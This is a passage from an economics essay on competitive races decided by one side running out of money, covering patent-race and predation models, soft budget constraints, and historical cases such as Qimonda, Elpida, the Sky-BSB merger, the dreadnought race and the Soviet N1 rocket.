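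Another equilibrium exists if the bidders have no budget limits. In *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2022), once only two rivals are still bidding for a dollar in five-cent steps, the one who is behind bids again with a probability of 90%. Starting from bids of 5 and 10 cents, the price would pass a dollar about 14% of the time. Experimenters have seen far more escalation than this.

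Spite could explain more of it. In *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues consider two bidders who each care at least as much about the other's loss as about their own profit. With $2.50 each, they end up bidding $2.50 and $1.50, even though each knows the other's budget and motives. A company might behave the same way for commercial reasons if weakening a rival in one market helped the company in another.

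The dollar auction therefore shows that people will escalate when nobody's budget is in serious doubt, so a ruinous fight between firms is weak evidence that either one hid its finances. The auction is less informative about whether a firm in B's position would quit. Testing that would require an experiment in which the players know from the start that one of them has less money and that the smaller budget will limit how long that player can continue.

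Practice may also matter. The players who came close to the theory in Oprea and colleagues' experiment had many rounds to learn. A firm in a technology race may get only one, so in that respect it is more like a first-time bidder in a dollar auction.

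## Patent races in which money can run out

A firm in a patent race may have good reason to keep spending until its money runs out, even if it knows its rival's money will last longer, because each year of research brings some chance of making the discovery. In a war of attrition, such a firm should usually quit at the start, so forced exit is less puzzling in a patent race. How often it happens depends on how quickly the firms make discoveries relative to how long their money lasts.

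### What research spending buys

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled firms competing for a reward that goes only to the first to introduce an innovation. Each firm makes a single payment at the start, which sets its hazard rate of discovery. Loury found that each firm invests less when it has more rivals, because its payment is less likely to win the reward. For a given number of firms, each still invests more than would be best for society.

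Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed how the firms pay. A firm pays a fixed cost F to enter and then x per year until somebody makes the discovery. If x buys a hazard rate of h and the rivals' rates add up to a, the firm's expected profit is

(hV − x) / (a + h + r) − F.

Apart from the entry cost, this is the formula used earlier for two equal firms in the last stage of a race. But here each firm spends more when it has more rivals, the opposite of Loury's result. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100, being in the race was worth about 33 to a firm with one rival and 60 to a firm alone. A firm that makes the discovery collects 100 but gives up its place in the race, so it gains about 67 if it has a rival and only 40 if it doesn't. It therefore has more reason to hurry when it has a rival.

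The timing of payment also determines whether a firm can run out of money. Loury's firm needs enough money to enter, and after that nothing can force it out. Lee and Wilde's firm keeps spending throughout the race and could run out if the race lasted long enough, but they assume it can always pay.

*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) lets firms change their spending as the race goes on. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) points out that effort varies over time in Reinganum's model partly because all competition stops at a fixed date and the model discounts costs but not the benefits of the innovation. If the race has no end date and both are discounted, firms never change their effort. A common end date is a little like having every firm run out of money at the same time, so no firm can outlast another.

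Doraszelski also gives an example of how much racing can add to costs. If the prize is scaled up to $20 billion, each of two identical firms spends about $1.2 billion a year, and the first discovery takes three years on average. If the firms coordinated to maximise their joint profit, each would spend about $0.3 billion a year and the discovery would take almost six years. Racing therefore nearly quadruples each firm's annual spending and roughly halves the time to discovery. This result depends on the winner taking everything. If the loser can copy the invention immediately at no cost, both firms spend too little, because each would like the other to do the research.

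### Laggards that give up early

Fudenberg and colleagues observe that these memoryless contests are not really races, because no firm can ever pull ahead. They also study a race in which progress accumulates.

The first firm to complete a set number of steps wins the prize. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one, and it must choose before seeing its rival's choice. If both finish in the same period, the one that went further wins, and if they tie, each has an even chance of winning.

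Suppose the prize is 100, a single step costs 8 and a double step costs 20. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. The leader can guarantee a profit of 80 by taking a double step, but would prefer to take a single step if the follower is about to quit. A follower that takes a double step gains 30 on average if the leader takes a single step, and loses 20 if the leader takes a double step. In equilibrium, the leader takes a double step 60% of the time, the follower quits 76% of the time, and the follower's expected profit is zero.

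A follower two steps behind gives up because being one step behind is worth nothing. The leader will take at least one step, so even a double step, which costs 20, would leave the follower at least one step behind in the next period. The follower therefore quits at once, and the leader finishes at the cheaper pace. If firms can observe each other more often, the lead needed to make a rival quit shrinks, and in the limit any lead is enough.

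In this model, a larger prize keeps the firms competing for longer. With a prize of 100, two level firms will both take double steps for certain once they have four or fewer steps to go. With a prize of 140, they will do so once they have six or fewer to go. Fudenberg and colleagues regard most of this extra effort as waste, unless society gains enough from having the invention sooner.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) reaches a similar conclusion about two players racing to a finishing line. The winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner's behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. Who wins depends on, among other things, how much each player values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future and how efficiently it makes progress.

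These results weaken when progress depends partly on chance, because a laggard that could still get lucky may slow down instead of leaving. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap between them narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race, where the leader does more research and both firms speed up if the follower catches up.

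The evidence is mixed on whether leaders or laggards innovate more. *Cash Breeds Success* (Schroth and Szalay, 2010) cites a study by Lerner of disk drive makers between 1971 and 1988, in which the leaders were less likely than the laggards to improve their drives. It also cites work by Blundell and others on British pharmaceutical firms, which found that the leading firms innovated more often. One possible reason for the difference is that any disk drive maker that innovated was rewarded, whereas in drugs most of the reward goes to whichever firm is first.

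In any of these models, a firm that quits after falling behind does so voluntarily. More cash would not have kept it in the race, though the firm may blame its finances for closing the project.

### Adding a runway

Now let money run out. Go back to a race without steps, in which firm A makes the discovery at a rate of λA a year and firm B at a rate of λB. B has a runway of R years, and A's is longer. B is forced out before any discovery if neither firm succeeds within R years, which has a probability of

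e^(−(λA + λB)R).

Suppose A's runway is six years and B's is four, and each firm has a discovery rate of 0.15 a year. Their combined rate is 0.30, so the chance that four years pass without a discovery is e^(−1.2), or 30%. In the other 70% of cases one of them succeeds, and since they are equally fast, each wins in 35% of all cases. If B runs out of money first, A has a 26% chance of succeeding in its remaining two years. That adds about 8 percentage points, so A wins 43% of the time. In the remaining 22% of cases both firms run out of money and neither wins.

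The outcome changes a great deal with the speed of discovery:

| Discovery rate of each firm | B forced out before any discovery | A wins | B wins | Nobody wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 a year | 2% | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 0.15 a year | 30% | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| 0.05 a year | 67% | 23% | 16% | 61% |

At the fastest rate, the first discovery takes one year on average, and B's shorter runway hardly matters. At the slowest rate, it takes ten years, and the most likely result is that both firms run out of money. Whether a four-year runway is long enough depends on the rate of discovery, so a firm's cash balance alone is a poor guide to its risk of running out.

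Even in the slow race, A rarely wins because B ran out of money. B is forced out 67% of the time, but A then makes the discovery in only about 6% of all races. If A had unlimited money, it would always make the discovery eventually unless B made it first, and its overall chance of winning would be 84%. By the test set out earlier, running out of money decides none of these races. In the slow race, its most common result is that both A and B drop out.

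B can be right to stay in the race even though it knows that A has more money, because the poorer firm can always get lucky. In Leininger's contest, by contrast, the budgets and the order of play determine the winner in advance. Suppose B spends $2 billion a year pursuing a $20 billion prize. With a success rate of 0.15 a year, its expected gain is $3 billion a year, and it should continue until its money runs out. With a rate of 0.05, the expected gain is only $1 billion a year, and B should never have entered. The prize would have to be worth more than $40 billion, or 20 years of B's spending, for B to stay in this slower race. Unless firms overestimate their chances, they will therefore enter the races most likely to exhaust their money only if the prize is very large.

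A firm with a short runway also has to decide how fast to spend. Suppose B, with a discovery rate of 0.15, doubles its spending, so that its money lasts two years instead of four. If this doubles its rate, its chance of winning rises from 35% to 40%, because A has less time to get there first. But in Doraszelski's example, cost rises with the square of speed, so doubling its spending would make B only about 41% faster, and its chance would fall to 30%. B would do better to halve its spending, which would stretch its runway to eight years, let it outlast A and raise its chance of winning to 37%. Whether a firm short of money should speed up or slow down depends on how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish.

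The formula assumes that the discovery is possible and that the firms learn nothing about it from years of failure. If they did learn something, B might give up before its money ran out. The formula also fixes B's runway at the start, although a promising result might bring in new investors and a rival's progress might scare them off. The percentages are best read as an illustration of how speed and runway interact, since nobody knows a real laboratory's hazard rate to within a factor of three.

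### Cash and drug patents

Schroth and Szalay studied whether money affects who wins patent races. In their model, a firm needs a fixed sum to enter and borrows whatever it can't pay itself from an investor, who cannot check how hard the firm works. The firm repays the investor partly with a share of the profits from winning, which weakens its incentive to work. A firm that has promised the investor 40% of a $20 billion prize will work only as hard as it would for $12 billion. A richer firm borrows less, so it keeps more of the prize and works harder.

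A richer firm may also make its rival work harder, but in the two-firm model the richer firm's own extra effort always has the larger effect on who wins. If its rivals are strong enough, a poor firm may get no funding, because no contract would both repay the investor and leave the firm with enough reason to work. Lack of money can therefore keep a firm out of the race, but it cannot force the firm out halfway, since the firm pays the fixed sum at the start and then contributes only effort.

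Schroth and Szalay tested the prediction on US drug and biotechnology patents awarded between 1975 and 1999. They chose drugs because firms in that industry need patents to earn back the cost of research. Firms often file related patents together, so Schroth and Szalay treated all the patents that a firm filed in the same week as a single race. They could match 8,399 of the 37,283 such groups owned by corporations to winners with published accounts. They measured a patent's value by the number of later citations.

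The records show who won each patent but not who else was trying, so the study had to guess the losers. It picked 14 firms for each race, always including the actual winner. Four were the firms with the most important earlier patents among those the new patent cited. The other ten were the firms with the best predicted chance of winning among those that had won a drug patent in the same five-year period. The study then estimated how each firm's chance of winning depended on its cash, total assets and patenting record compared with those of the other 13.

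Cash and success could be correlated even if cash does not help firms win, since a firm may build up cash for a race it expects to win. To deal with this, they used instruments, which are variables that predict a firm's cash but should not otherwise affect whether it wins. These included the firm's own cash, debt, assets and sales two and three years before it applied for the patent, and the average finances and patenting experience of its rivals. The instruments based on the firm's own history are the weak point, because better chemists might have raised both its earlier sales and its later chance of a patent. Controlling for past patents removes only part of that problem.

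For the most-cited quarter of patents awarded from 1995 to 1999, a firm's average chance of winning was 0.08. Having one standard deviation more cash raised that chance by 0.047, or almost 60%. The same increase in total assets, which a firm can pledge to lenders, roughly doubled it. Cash mattered most for such patents in this period. In the four earlier five-year periods, one standard deviation more cash raised a firm's chance by between 0.013 and 0.030.

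The results were also weaker for less valuable patents. When Schroth and Szalay left total assets out of the model, cash had no clear effect before 1985 except among the most-cited patents. In that model, firms with more cash were less likely to win patents in the least-cited quarter for 1975 to 1979. Schroth and Szalay suggest that firms never raced for many of the little-cited patents, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results.

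Data on research spending better fit the idea that cash helps firms win by letting them do more research. For the most-cited patents, a firm with 1% more cash spent about 0.4% more on R&D in 1990 to 1994, and about 1.3% more in 1995 to 1999.

Schroth and Szalay acknowledge that their theory is simple compared with the firms in their sample, and that they predicted which firms were racing rather than observing them. A little-known firm appears in the data for races it won but not for those it nearly won. If such firms were also young and short of money, the study may understate the effect of cash. The sample contains only publicly traded companies, and Schroth and Szalay conjecture that money matters even more for private firms and start-ups. They also did not follow individual firms over time, so they could not see whether a loser later ran short of money.

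The most serious gap in the patent data for studying exhaustion is that the sample includes only races that someone won. Races in which every competitor ran out of money left no patent, and according to the runway formula, those are the races in which discovery was slowest and exhaustion mattered most.

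## How investors, rivals and governments set the limit

A firm that has $8 billion and burns $2 billion a year can last four years without new funding, but most firms in expensive races hope to raise more. As Bolton, Brodley and Riordan explain in *Predatory Pricing*, outside investors usually commit money in stages and threaten to stop if early results are poor. Lenders can refuse new credit, venture capitalists can skip the next round, and shareholders can decline to buy more shares. The firm's real budget therefore depends on what these funders will think of its prospects next year.

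### Investors who depend on each other

A firm can fail simply because an investor believes it will. Suppose a firm needs $2 billion to finish a project, and two investors could each supply half. If both invest, the project has an 80% chance of success, and success pays each of them $2 billion. If only one invests, the firm runs out of money halfway and that investor loses everything.

If both investors put in $1 billion, each expects to get back $1.6 billion, so neither has a reason to pull out. But if each expects the other to refuse, neither has a reason to go ahead. An investor should join only if it thinks the other is at least 62.5% likely to do so, since 62.5% of $1.6 billion is $1 billion. If a rumour lowers that figure to 50% for both, they both refuse and the firm closes, even though the project's technical prospects haven't changed. The firm was forced out while it still had a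 technical path, so if a rival then won with what it already had, exhaustion would have decided the race.

Investors' doubts about each other can stop a weaker project more easily. If the project had a 60% chance of success, each investor would have to be 83% sure that the other would invest. A single investor with $2 billion would not have this problem, and two investors could avoid it with a contract that binds each only if the other signs. Yearly funding rounds make the problem harder to avoid, because this year's investors depend on next year's, who haven't signed anything.

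### The long purse

A rival may also try to make a competitor run out of money. In the "long purse" theory of predation, a rich firm cuts its prices until both it and a poorer competitor lose money, waits for the competitor to run out, and then raises prices again. Telser (1966) gave an early account of this theory.

Economists found two problems with this. One is that the attack may cost the attacker more than the victim. In a 1958 study of the Standard Oil trial, John McGee pointed out that a dominant firm has to cut prices on far more sales than its rival. If it sells nine barrels for each one of its rival's, and both lose a dollar a barrel, it loses nine dollars for every dollar the rival loses.

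The other problem is that a sound firm should be able to borrow. If a firm will be worth $5 billion once the price war ends and needs $1 billion to survive it, a lender can profit by supplying the money. The attacker should foresee this and not start the war. Bolton and colleagues write that economists no longer accept the simple long purse theory, except in some regulated industries, because it ignores such lenders.

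### A loan that gives a rival a reason to attack

Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, explained why the lender might not step in. When investors cannot see how well a firm is doing, the best way to make it pay them back may be to threaten to cut off its funding after a poor result, which gives a rich rival a reason to cause one.

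*Financial Predation by the 'Weak'* (Bougheas and Thananittayaudom, 2005) has the easiest version of the contract to follow. A firm with no money of its own must borrow K at the start of each of two years. A good year, which has probability p, brings in revenue of S, and a bad year brings in nothing. Only the firm knows which kind of year it has had. Let K be $1 billion, p 80% and S $4 billion.

Nobody would lend to this firm for a single year, even though each year costs $1 billion and brings in $3.2 billion on average, because the firm would always report a bad year and keep the money.

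With two years, the investor can make the second loan depend on a repayment, Z, at the end of the first. The firm will repay nothing at the end of the second year, because by then the investor has nothing left to withhold. So Z has to cover both loans. The investor lends K for certain, lends K again with probability p, and receives Z with probability p. It breaks even if

Z = K(1 + p) / p,

which is $2.25 billion here. After a good first year, the firm can pay Z and get a second year worth pS on average, or hide the good result and get nothing more. It pays as long as

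Z ≤ pS,

which is $3.2 billion here, so the contract works. But if the first year is bad, the investor has to refuse the second loan even though the second year's prospects are as good as ever. Without that threat, the firm would never repay anything.

In Bougheas and Thananittayaudom's model, a rival with plenty of cash can expand its output until the price falls so far that the firm takes in slightly less than it owes, even in a good year. The investor then cuts the firm off, and the rival has the market to itself in the second year. Suppose the rival earns $1 billion a year when it shares the market and $3 billion when it is alone. The firm already had a 20% chance of having a bad year and losing its funding, so the attack adds an expected 80% of $2 billion, or $1.6 billion. The attack is worthwhile if it costs the rival less than that in the first year.

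In their 1988 working paper, *Agency Problems, Financial Contracting, and Predation*, Bolton and Scharfstein stress that everyone in their model knows the firm's production is worth funding. A rival's attack works by damaging the firm's relationship with its creditor.

The investor would struggle to excuse only the missed payments that were the rival's fault. Bolton and colleagues argue that an outsider often cannot tell whether a price war or bad management caused a loss, and that proving the cause in court would be slow and uncertain. The investor also cannot promise to lend again whatever happens, because the firm would then have no reason to repay.

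In Bolton and Scharfstein's compromise, the investor softens the threat to cut off funding enough to make an attack less attractive, but this also gives the firm less reason to be honest. In the example, suppose the investor promises a 25% chance of a second loan even after a missed payment. The repayment rises to about $2.31 billion, which the firm will still pay after a good year. The attack is now worth only $1.2 billion to the rival, so a rival that would have to give up $1.4 billion to attack leaves the firm alone. The investor can't promise much more than this, because at a 30% chance the firm would do better to hide a good year.

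Bougheas and Thananittayaudom find that a firm can also defend itself by producing less, so that driving it out is no longer worth the cost. In a numerical example, a firm that would otherwise have been larger than its rival ends up smaller. If no contract can prevent the attack, the investor foresees it and never funds the firm, so a rival's wealth can keep a firm from ever entering the race.

### Cable television in Sacramento

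Bolton and colleagues illustrate the theory with a fight over cable television in Sacramento, California. A new company borrowed $6 million and built a system that passed 5,000 homes, as the first step into a market of 400,000. It planned to pay for the rest mostly with bank loans. The established company responded by cutting its price there to as little as $1 a month for some customers and giving free colour televisions to people who had signed up with the entrant.

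The entrant needed 25% to 30% of the homes, or at least 1,250, to break even. It got 170, stopped expanding after eight months and eventually abandoned an investment of almost $5 million. The established company had spent about $1 million on the campaign and estimated that keeping the entrant out saved it $16.5 million a year. One of its internal memos discussed sending a message to the entrant's bankers.

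The company clearly had the entrant's funding in mind, but it is less clear that the entrant ran out of money. Its main owners were wealthy property developers who never tried to use their line of credit and were unwilling to risk more of their own fortunes on a business they didn't know. The exit was therefore forced only if the firm is considered separately from its owners, who chose not to invest more. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge other possible reasons for the exit, including tighter credit, though people involved in the case told them that credit tightened only later. The two sides settled during the trial for $12 million, so no court decided the question.

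Nobody knows how common such attacks are. Bolton and colleagues compare two surveys of American court cases about predatory pricing of any kind. Roland Koller found attempts in 7 of 23 cases and success in 4, while Zerbe and Cooper found predatory pricing in 27 of 40. Both surveys leave out disputes that settled early or never reached court.

### A reputation for never quitting

A firm may fight a rival at a loss to discourage the next one. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) studies an established firm that faces a series of possible entrants, one at a time. Suppose each entrant gains $0.5 billion if the firm lets it in, loses $0.5 billion if the firm fights, and gets nothing if it stays out. The established firm earns $2 billion if the entrant stays out, earns nothing if it lets the entrant in, and loses $1 billion if it fights.

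If everyone knows these figures, the firm cannot build a reputation for fighting. It will give way to the last entrant because there are no later ones to deter, and by backward induction it will give way to all the earlier ones too.

Kreps and Wilson add a small chance that the firm likes fighting. A firm that doesn't will still fight early on, since giving way once would reveal that it doesn't. With these payoffs, the chance needed to keep an entrant out is one in two for the last entrant, one in four for the one before, and about one in a thousand when ten are left. The firm rarely has to fight, because the early entrants expect a fight and stay away.

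If the firm instead faces one rival repeatedly, and the rival might also be a type that never quits, the result is a war of attrition. Each side keeps fighting partly to look like that type, and the longer it lasts, the more likely the other side thinks it is. In a continuous version of the game with the same payoffs, a 1% chance that the established firm never gives way balances a 10% chance that the rival never leaves, because the established firm gains more from winning relative to the cost of fighting. If the established firm's chance of being that type were 4%, the rival would give up at the start half the time.

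These numbers call for some caution. Kreps and Wilson themselves suspected that a theorist could get almost any result from such a game by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, and the firms in their model never run out of money. A firm whose accounts show six months of cash cannot convince anyone that it will fight for ten years, even if it would rather fight than quit. Reputation probably helps most when a firm has money and expects other contests, and a start-up in its only race may have neither.

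### Bidding up scarce inputs

A firm can also shorten a rival's runway by driving up the price of things the rival needs. Suppose firms A and B from the earlier examples, with $12 billion and $8 billion, each spend half of their $2 billion a year on specialised chips. A buys up spare supply, and the price of chips rises by 50%. If both pay the new price, both runways shrink by a fifth and A gains no relative advantage. If A has a long-term contract at the old price, its runway stays at six years while B's falls from four years to 3.2.

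In a patent race where each firm has a discovery rate of 0.15 a year, this lowers B's chance of winning from 35% to 31% but raises A's only from 43% to 44%, and A has also paid for chips it didn't need. The main effect is to increase the chance that nobody makes the discovery.

The effect can be much larger in a war of attrition. If B had the long-term contract and chip prices more than doubled, A's $12 billion would last less than four years. A, rather than B, should then quit at the start.

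### Budgets that a rescuer might extend

A firm has a soft budget constraint when it expects an outside rescuer to provide more money if it reaches its spending limit. The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea to explain how state-owned firms behaved in socialist economies, where they could count on the state to cover their losses. According to *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003), economists now apply it widely to market economies too. The American government's rescue of the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 is one example.

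Governments often rescue projects even when they would have liked to rule out a rescue in advance. Suppose a government spends $5 billion on a project, then learns that finishing it will take another $2 billion and that the result will be worth $3 billion. It would not have started had it known this, but the $5 billion is gone, so spending $2 billion more to get $3 billion makes sense. A manager who expects this has little reason to avoid such projects or to stop them early. A government with a soft budget constraint cannot cut off a firm that is still worth funding, as the investor in Bolton and Scharfstein's model must be able to do.

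The chance of a rescue can prolong a contest that would otherwise end on the first day. Take A and B again, without the change in chip prices, in a war of attrition for a $20 billion prize. If B has no chance of a rescue, it should quit immediately. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a government will give B another $6 billion when its money runs out after four years. A quits if B gets the money, because B can then outlast it, and otherwise B is out. Each firm therefore has an even chance of winning $20 billion by spending $8 billion, so both should fight for the full four years, spending $16 billion between them.

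If the chance of a rescue is above 60%, staying is no longer worth $8 billion to A, so A quits on the first day and the government never has to pay. If the chance is below 40%, B quits. The long fight happens only when the chance is between 40% and 60% and neither firm can be confident about what the government will do.

A rescuer that covers losses as they arise can also prolong a fight between firms with unlimited funds. If a government pays half of B's annual losses of $2 billion, B is willing to wait even if A's exit rate is only 0.05 a year, rather than 0.10. In the mixed equilibrium, the average contest then lasts almost seven years instead of five.

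### One business or one division

A firm with a single business has to persuade outsiders to keep funding it, and it closes if it can't. A division of a large company, such as an AI laboratory inside a search or software business, can draw on its parent's other profits. Cutting the division's revenue is a poor way to drive it out, because the parent can see the accounts and knows whether a price war explains the losses. In Sacramento, a national newspaper chain owned almost all of the established cable company, so an entrant had little hope of exhausting the cable company's funds.

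A division with a rich parent company may still leave a market. Bougheas and Thananittayaudom describe a disagreement about how diversification affects this decision. Hilke and Nelson (1988) argued that a large diversified firm is more likely than a small one to leave when a rival attacks, because it has already paid to find other markets and can move to one of them cheaply. Levy (1989) argued the opposite, that a diversified firm deters rivals because it can shift assets into the market under attack.

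How long a company keeps funding a division in a technology race may depend on whether it has a better use for the money. A parent that earns $30 billion a year elsewhere could cover a $2 billion annual loss for decades, but it has to decide each year whether the race is still the best use of that $2 billion. If profits fell in an unrelated business, it might close a division whose research was going well. To the division's staff, this would look like running out of money, even though the company chose to leave the race.

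## Historical races said to be decided by exhaustion

In popular accounts of several famous races, the loser ran out of money. But a race counts as decided by exhaustion only if the loser still had a technical path forward, was forced to exit, and lost to a winner that did not need a decisive discovery. Of five well-known examples, only the memory chip race comes close to meeting all three conditions.

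### Memory chips

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) holds the data a computer is working on. One maker's chips can usually replace another's, so when the industry builds too many factories, prices fall for everyone. Two large makers became insolvent after such a fall: Qimonda of Germany in January 2009 and Elpida of Japan in February 2012.

A glut had kept DRAM prices near or below manufacturing cost for a year before Qimonda failed, according to Computerworld's *DRAM maker Qimonda files bankruptcy* (2009), and the financial crisis then made it hard to borrow for new production lines. In *Financing Package for Qimonda Arranged* (2008), its parent company Infineon announced €325 million in rescue loans: €150 million from the German state of Saxony, €100 million from a Portuguese financial institution and €75 million from Infineon itself. A month later Qimonda needed another €300 million.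 The Local's *Qimonda files for insolvency protection* (2009) reported that the federal government and Saxony would guarantee a further €280 million only if Qimonda raised the €300 million. Saxony refused to put up more money, talks in Berlin failed, and Qimonda filed for insolvency on 23 January 2009, before any of the €325 million had arrived.

This looks like the earlier example of two investors who each refuse because they expect the other to refuse. But Qimonda's backers also had doubts about the company itself. The Local mentioned press reports that it had no convincing plan for survival. In a statement carried by Silicon Semiconductor, Qimonda blamed falling prices and its loss of access to capital, and called its new "Buried Wordline" chip design promising. A firm in need of a buyer would praise its technology in any case, so the statement is weak evidence that Qimonda still had a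 technical path.

The evidence for Elpida is better. Unlike the Taiwanese chipmakers, it was not behind in manufacturing technology when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Evertiq's *Elpida filing to affect 2012 DRAM market* (2012). It was clearly short of money. Reuters (2012) put its debts at 448 billion yen, about $5.5 billion, in the largest filing ever by a Japanese manufacturer. TechPowerUp, a computer hardware site, reported that Elpida had to repay nearly 40 billion yen to the government and another 80 billion in short-term bank loans, a total of about $1.5 billion. That was more than the $1.2 billion it had lost in 2011. Dividing Elpida's cash by its burn rate would have overstated how long its money would last, because it could run out on the day the loans fell due.

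The survivors had other sources of money. By late 2011 Samsung had 45% of the market, Hynix 22% and Elpida 12%. Samsung profited from specialised chips for phones, tablets and servers, while Elpida and other DRAM makers lost a combined $14 billion in three years, according to a Bloomberg story reposted as One River HK's *Elpida files for bankruptcy protection after bailout fails*. Hynix's shareholders gave it about $600 million in emergency funding during the slump that bankrupted Qimonda, according to a news report copied into an investors' forum thread, *Hat Qimonda ein Chance wieder aufzustehen?* (2009). The Japanese government invested 40 billion yen in Elpida in 2009, but Elpida could not get another rescue in 2012.

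Low prices alone do not explain why Elpida failed. In 2011 it lost 30 cents on every dollar of sales, while the DRAM business of the American firm Micron made 9 cents, according to figures in 451 Research's *Micron acquires bankrupt Elpida to consolidate DRAM market*. Elpida's president blamed the strong yen, according to De Maesschalck's *Elpida Memory files for bankruptcy* (2012). If that was the main cause, it supports the view that exhaustion decided the race, because an exchange rate can bankrupt a firm whose chips are as good as its rivals'. But Elpida had also spent heavily to keep up with Samsung and Hynix, and demand was shifting towards tablets, which used less DRAM than personal computers.

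The surviving firms did not need a discovery to benefit. DRAM prices in Asia jumped by as much as 21% when Qimonda announced in February 2009 that it would close its American factory (Patrizio, 2009, *Memory Glut Claims Its First Big Victim*). In a war of attrition, the remaining firms gain this way as soon as a rival leaves. Micron later bought Elpida, after which three firms expected to control up to 90% of a $30 billion market.

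Elpida passes the test as an independent company, although its factories and engineers stayed in the race under Micron. Qimonda probably passes too, though its exit was less clearly forced, because Infineon, which owned 77.5% of it, might have given it more money. But Infineon may have had little left to give. It had just reported a loss of €3 billion for itself and Qimonda, according to an American consular cable published by WikiLeaks (*Cable 09LEIPZIG4*, 2009).

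### British satellite television

Rupert Murdoch's Sky Television began broadcasting to Britain on 5 February 1989. Its rival, British Satellite Broadcasting (BSB), launched in 1990 after a year's technical delay. Their systems were incompatible, so households had to choose one dish or the other. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *British Rivals Fight `Star Wars'*, Sky was losing about $5 million a week in March 1990, and Murdoch was prepared to sustain losses for five years.

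BSB had spent $304 million on two satellites, and the government required it to use a new transmission standard. By late 1990 Sky had sold a million dishes and was losing £2 million a week, while BSB had sold fewer than 100,000 and was losing four times as much, according to Tekkiepix's *BSB how to blow a billion*. The Media Leader's *BSkyB* (1991) reports more customers for BSB, 175,000 homes, and a combined loss of £11 million a week for the two companies.

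At the end of October, BSB could not meet its next sales target and was struggling to arrange its next round of financing. Sky was also under severe financial pressure. According to Terra Media, Murdoch told Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher on 29 October that the companies would need to merge because both were losing money. They merged on 2 November.

A year later, The Media Leader put their combined losses at over £1.5 billion. The figure sometimes appears as £1.5 million, which must be a misprint, since the two companies were losing that much every day. *Simonds-Gooding's Brief Orbit* (Kruger, 1991) reports that BSB alone had lost more than £1 billion by the time of the merger. That leaves very roughly £500 million in losses for Sky before the merger and the combined company in its first year.

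Both companies had working systems, and the merged company needed no new technology to gain what The Media Leader called a virtual monopoly in British subscription television. Its weekly losses fell from £11 million to about £1.5 million. Buyers also no longer had to guess which system would survive, and an analyst quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1991) expected much faster take-up now that there was only one option.

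The race between Sky and BSB fails the test because neither company was forced to leave. BSB's shareholders chose to merge and received half of the new company, according to the Science Museum Group's *Sky Television*, even though BSB had far fewer customers. In the wars of attrition described earlier, one side has to give up the whole prize, but Sky and BSB could share it, and every week they delayed the merger cost them millions. BSB may have got such a large share because its shareholders could have threatened to keep paying until Sky ran out of money too. This is conjecture, but it fits Sky's poor finances.

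### The Anglo-German naval race

Before the First World War, Britain and Germany competed to build battleships, especially the large, fast type called dreadnoughts. According to the exhaustion account, Germany lost because its central government could not raise enough tax. When the German states united in 1871, they kept much of the power to tax because they feared that a well-funded central government would dominate them. Political parties also disagreed about whether property owners or workers should pay, so the government borrowed heavily.

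In December 1912 the Kaiser declared that the German people were ready to make any sacrifice for the military. Ferguson (1994), in *Public Finance and National Security*, argues that the Kaiser was wrong, and that imperial Germany paradoxically had a militaristic culture but a people reluctant to pay for the military.

But Germany could still increase its military spending. *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016) reports that Germany's leaders moved their spending priority from dreadnoughts to the army in the winter of 1911–12, and that parliament passed laws to expand the army in 1912 and 1913. The six European great powers together raised their military spending by about 50% between 1908 and 1913, but it was still a much smaller share of national output than it would be just before the Second World War. Germany was therefore far from any physical or economic limit, and the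 limit on its spending was political.

Stevenson gives strategic reasons for the change. During the Agadir crisis of 1911, a confrontation over Morocco, the navy had been little use for pressuring other countries. Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan in 1905 and had reorganised its army to mobilise faster. Germany faced rivals on land and at sea, while Britain kept its army spending stable.

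Britain did not need a new discovery to stay ahead in the naval race, and Germany could still build dreadnoughts. Germany's leaders chose to retreat from the race to pay for the army, which they considered more urgent. A shortage of money probably contributed to the decision, since better taxing powers might have allowed Germany to pay for both the army and the navy.

Germany kept building warships, and Stevenson says only that the naval race was losing impetus before the war. He adds that in 1914 German leaders may have been more willing to risk war because they expected the balance of large warships to move further against them. If so, falling behind made Germany more dangerous, even though it could still pay for its forces.

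### The Soviet Moon rocket

The N1 rocket was meant to take Soviet cosmonauts to the Moon. On 3 August 1964, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev approved a plan to land there before the Americans, more than three years after President Kennedy had committed the United States to a Moon landing. All four N1 launches failed, in February and July 1969, June 1971 and November 1972.

Siddiqi (2014) writes in *Fighting Each Other* that gridlock among managers, technical limits and economic shortages troubled the Soviet Moon programme from the start. According to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn't Beat Us To The Moon*, Khrushchev became less enthusiastic after the rocket's chief designer, Sergei Korolev, told him in 1963 that a landing would cost the equivalent of $40 billion. That estimate was well above the cost of the American Apollo programme, which Info Nexus' *The Space Race* gives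 as about $25.4 billion.

Money was short partly because the organisations building the Moon rocket were also building nuclear missiles, which the armed forces considered more important. In 1965 the defence minister told fellow officers that the country could not afford flights to the Moon, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*. The article ranks the shortage of money behind the late start and chaotic management. For example, after a commission rejected an engine designer's proposals for the N1, he joined another group and won approval for a competing Moon rocket.

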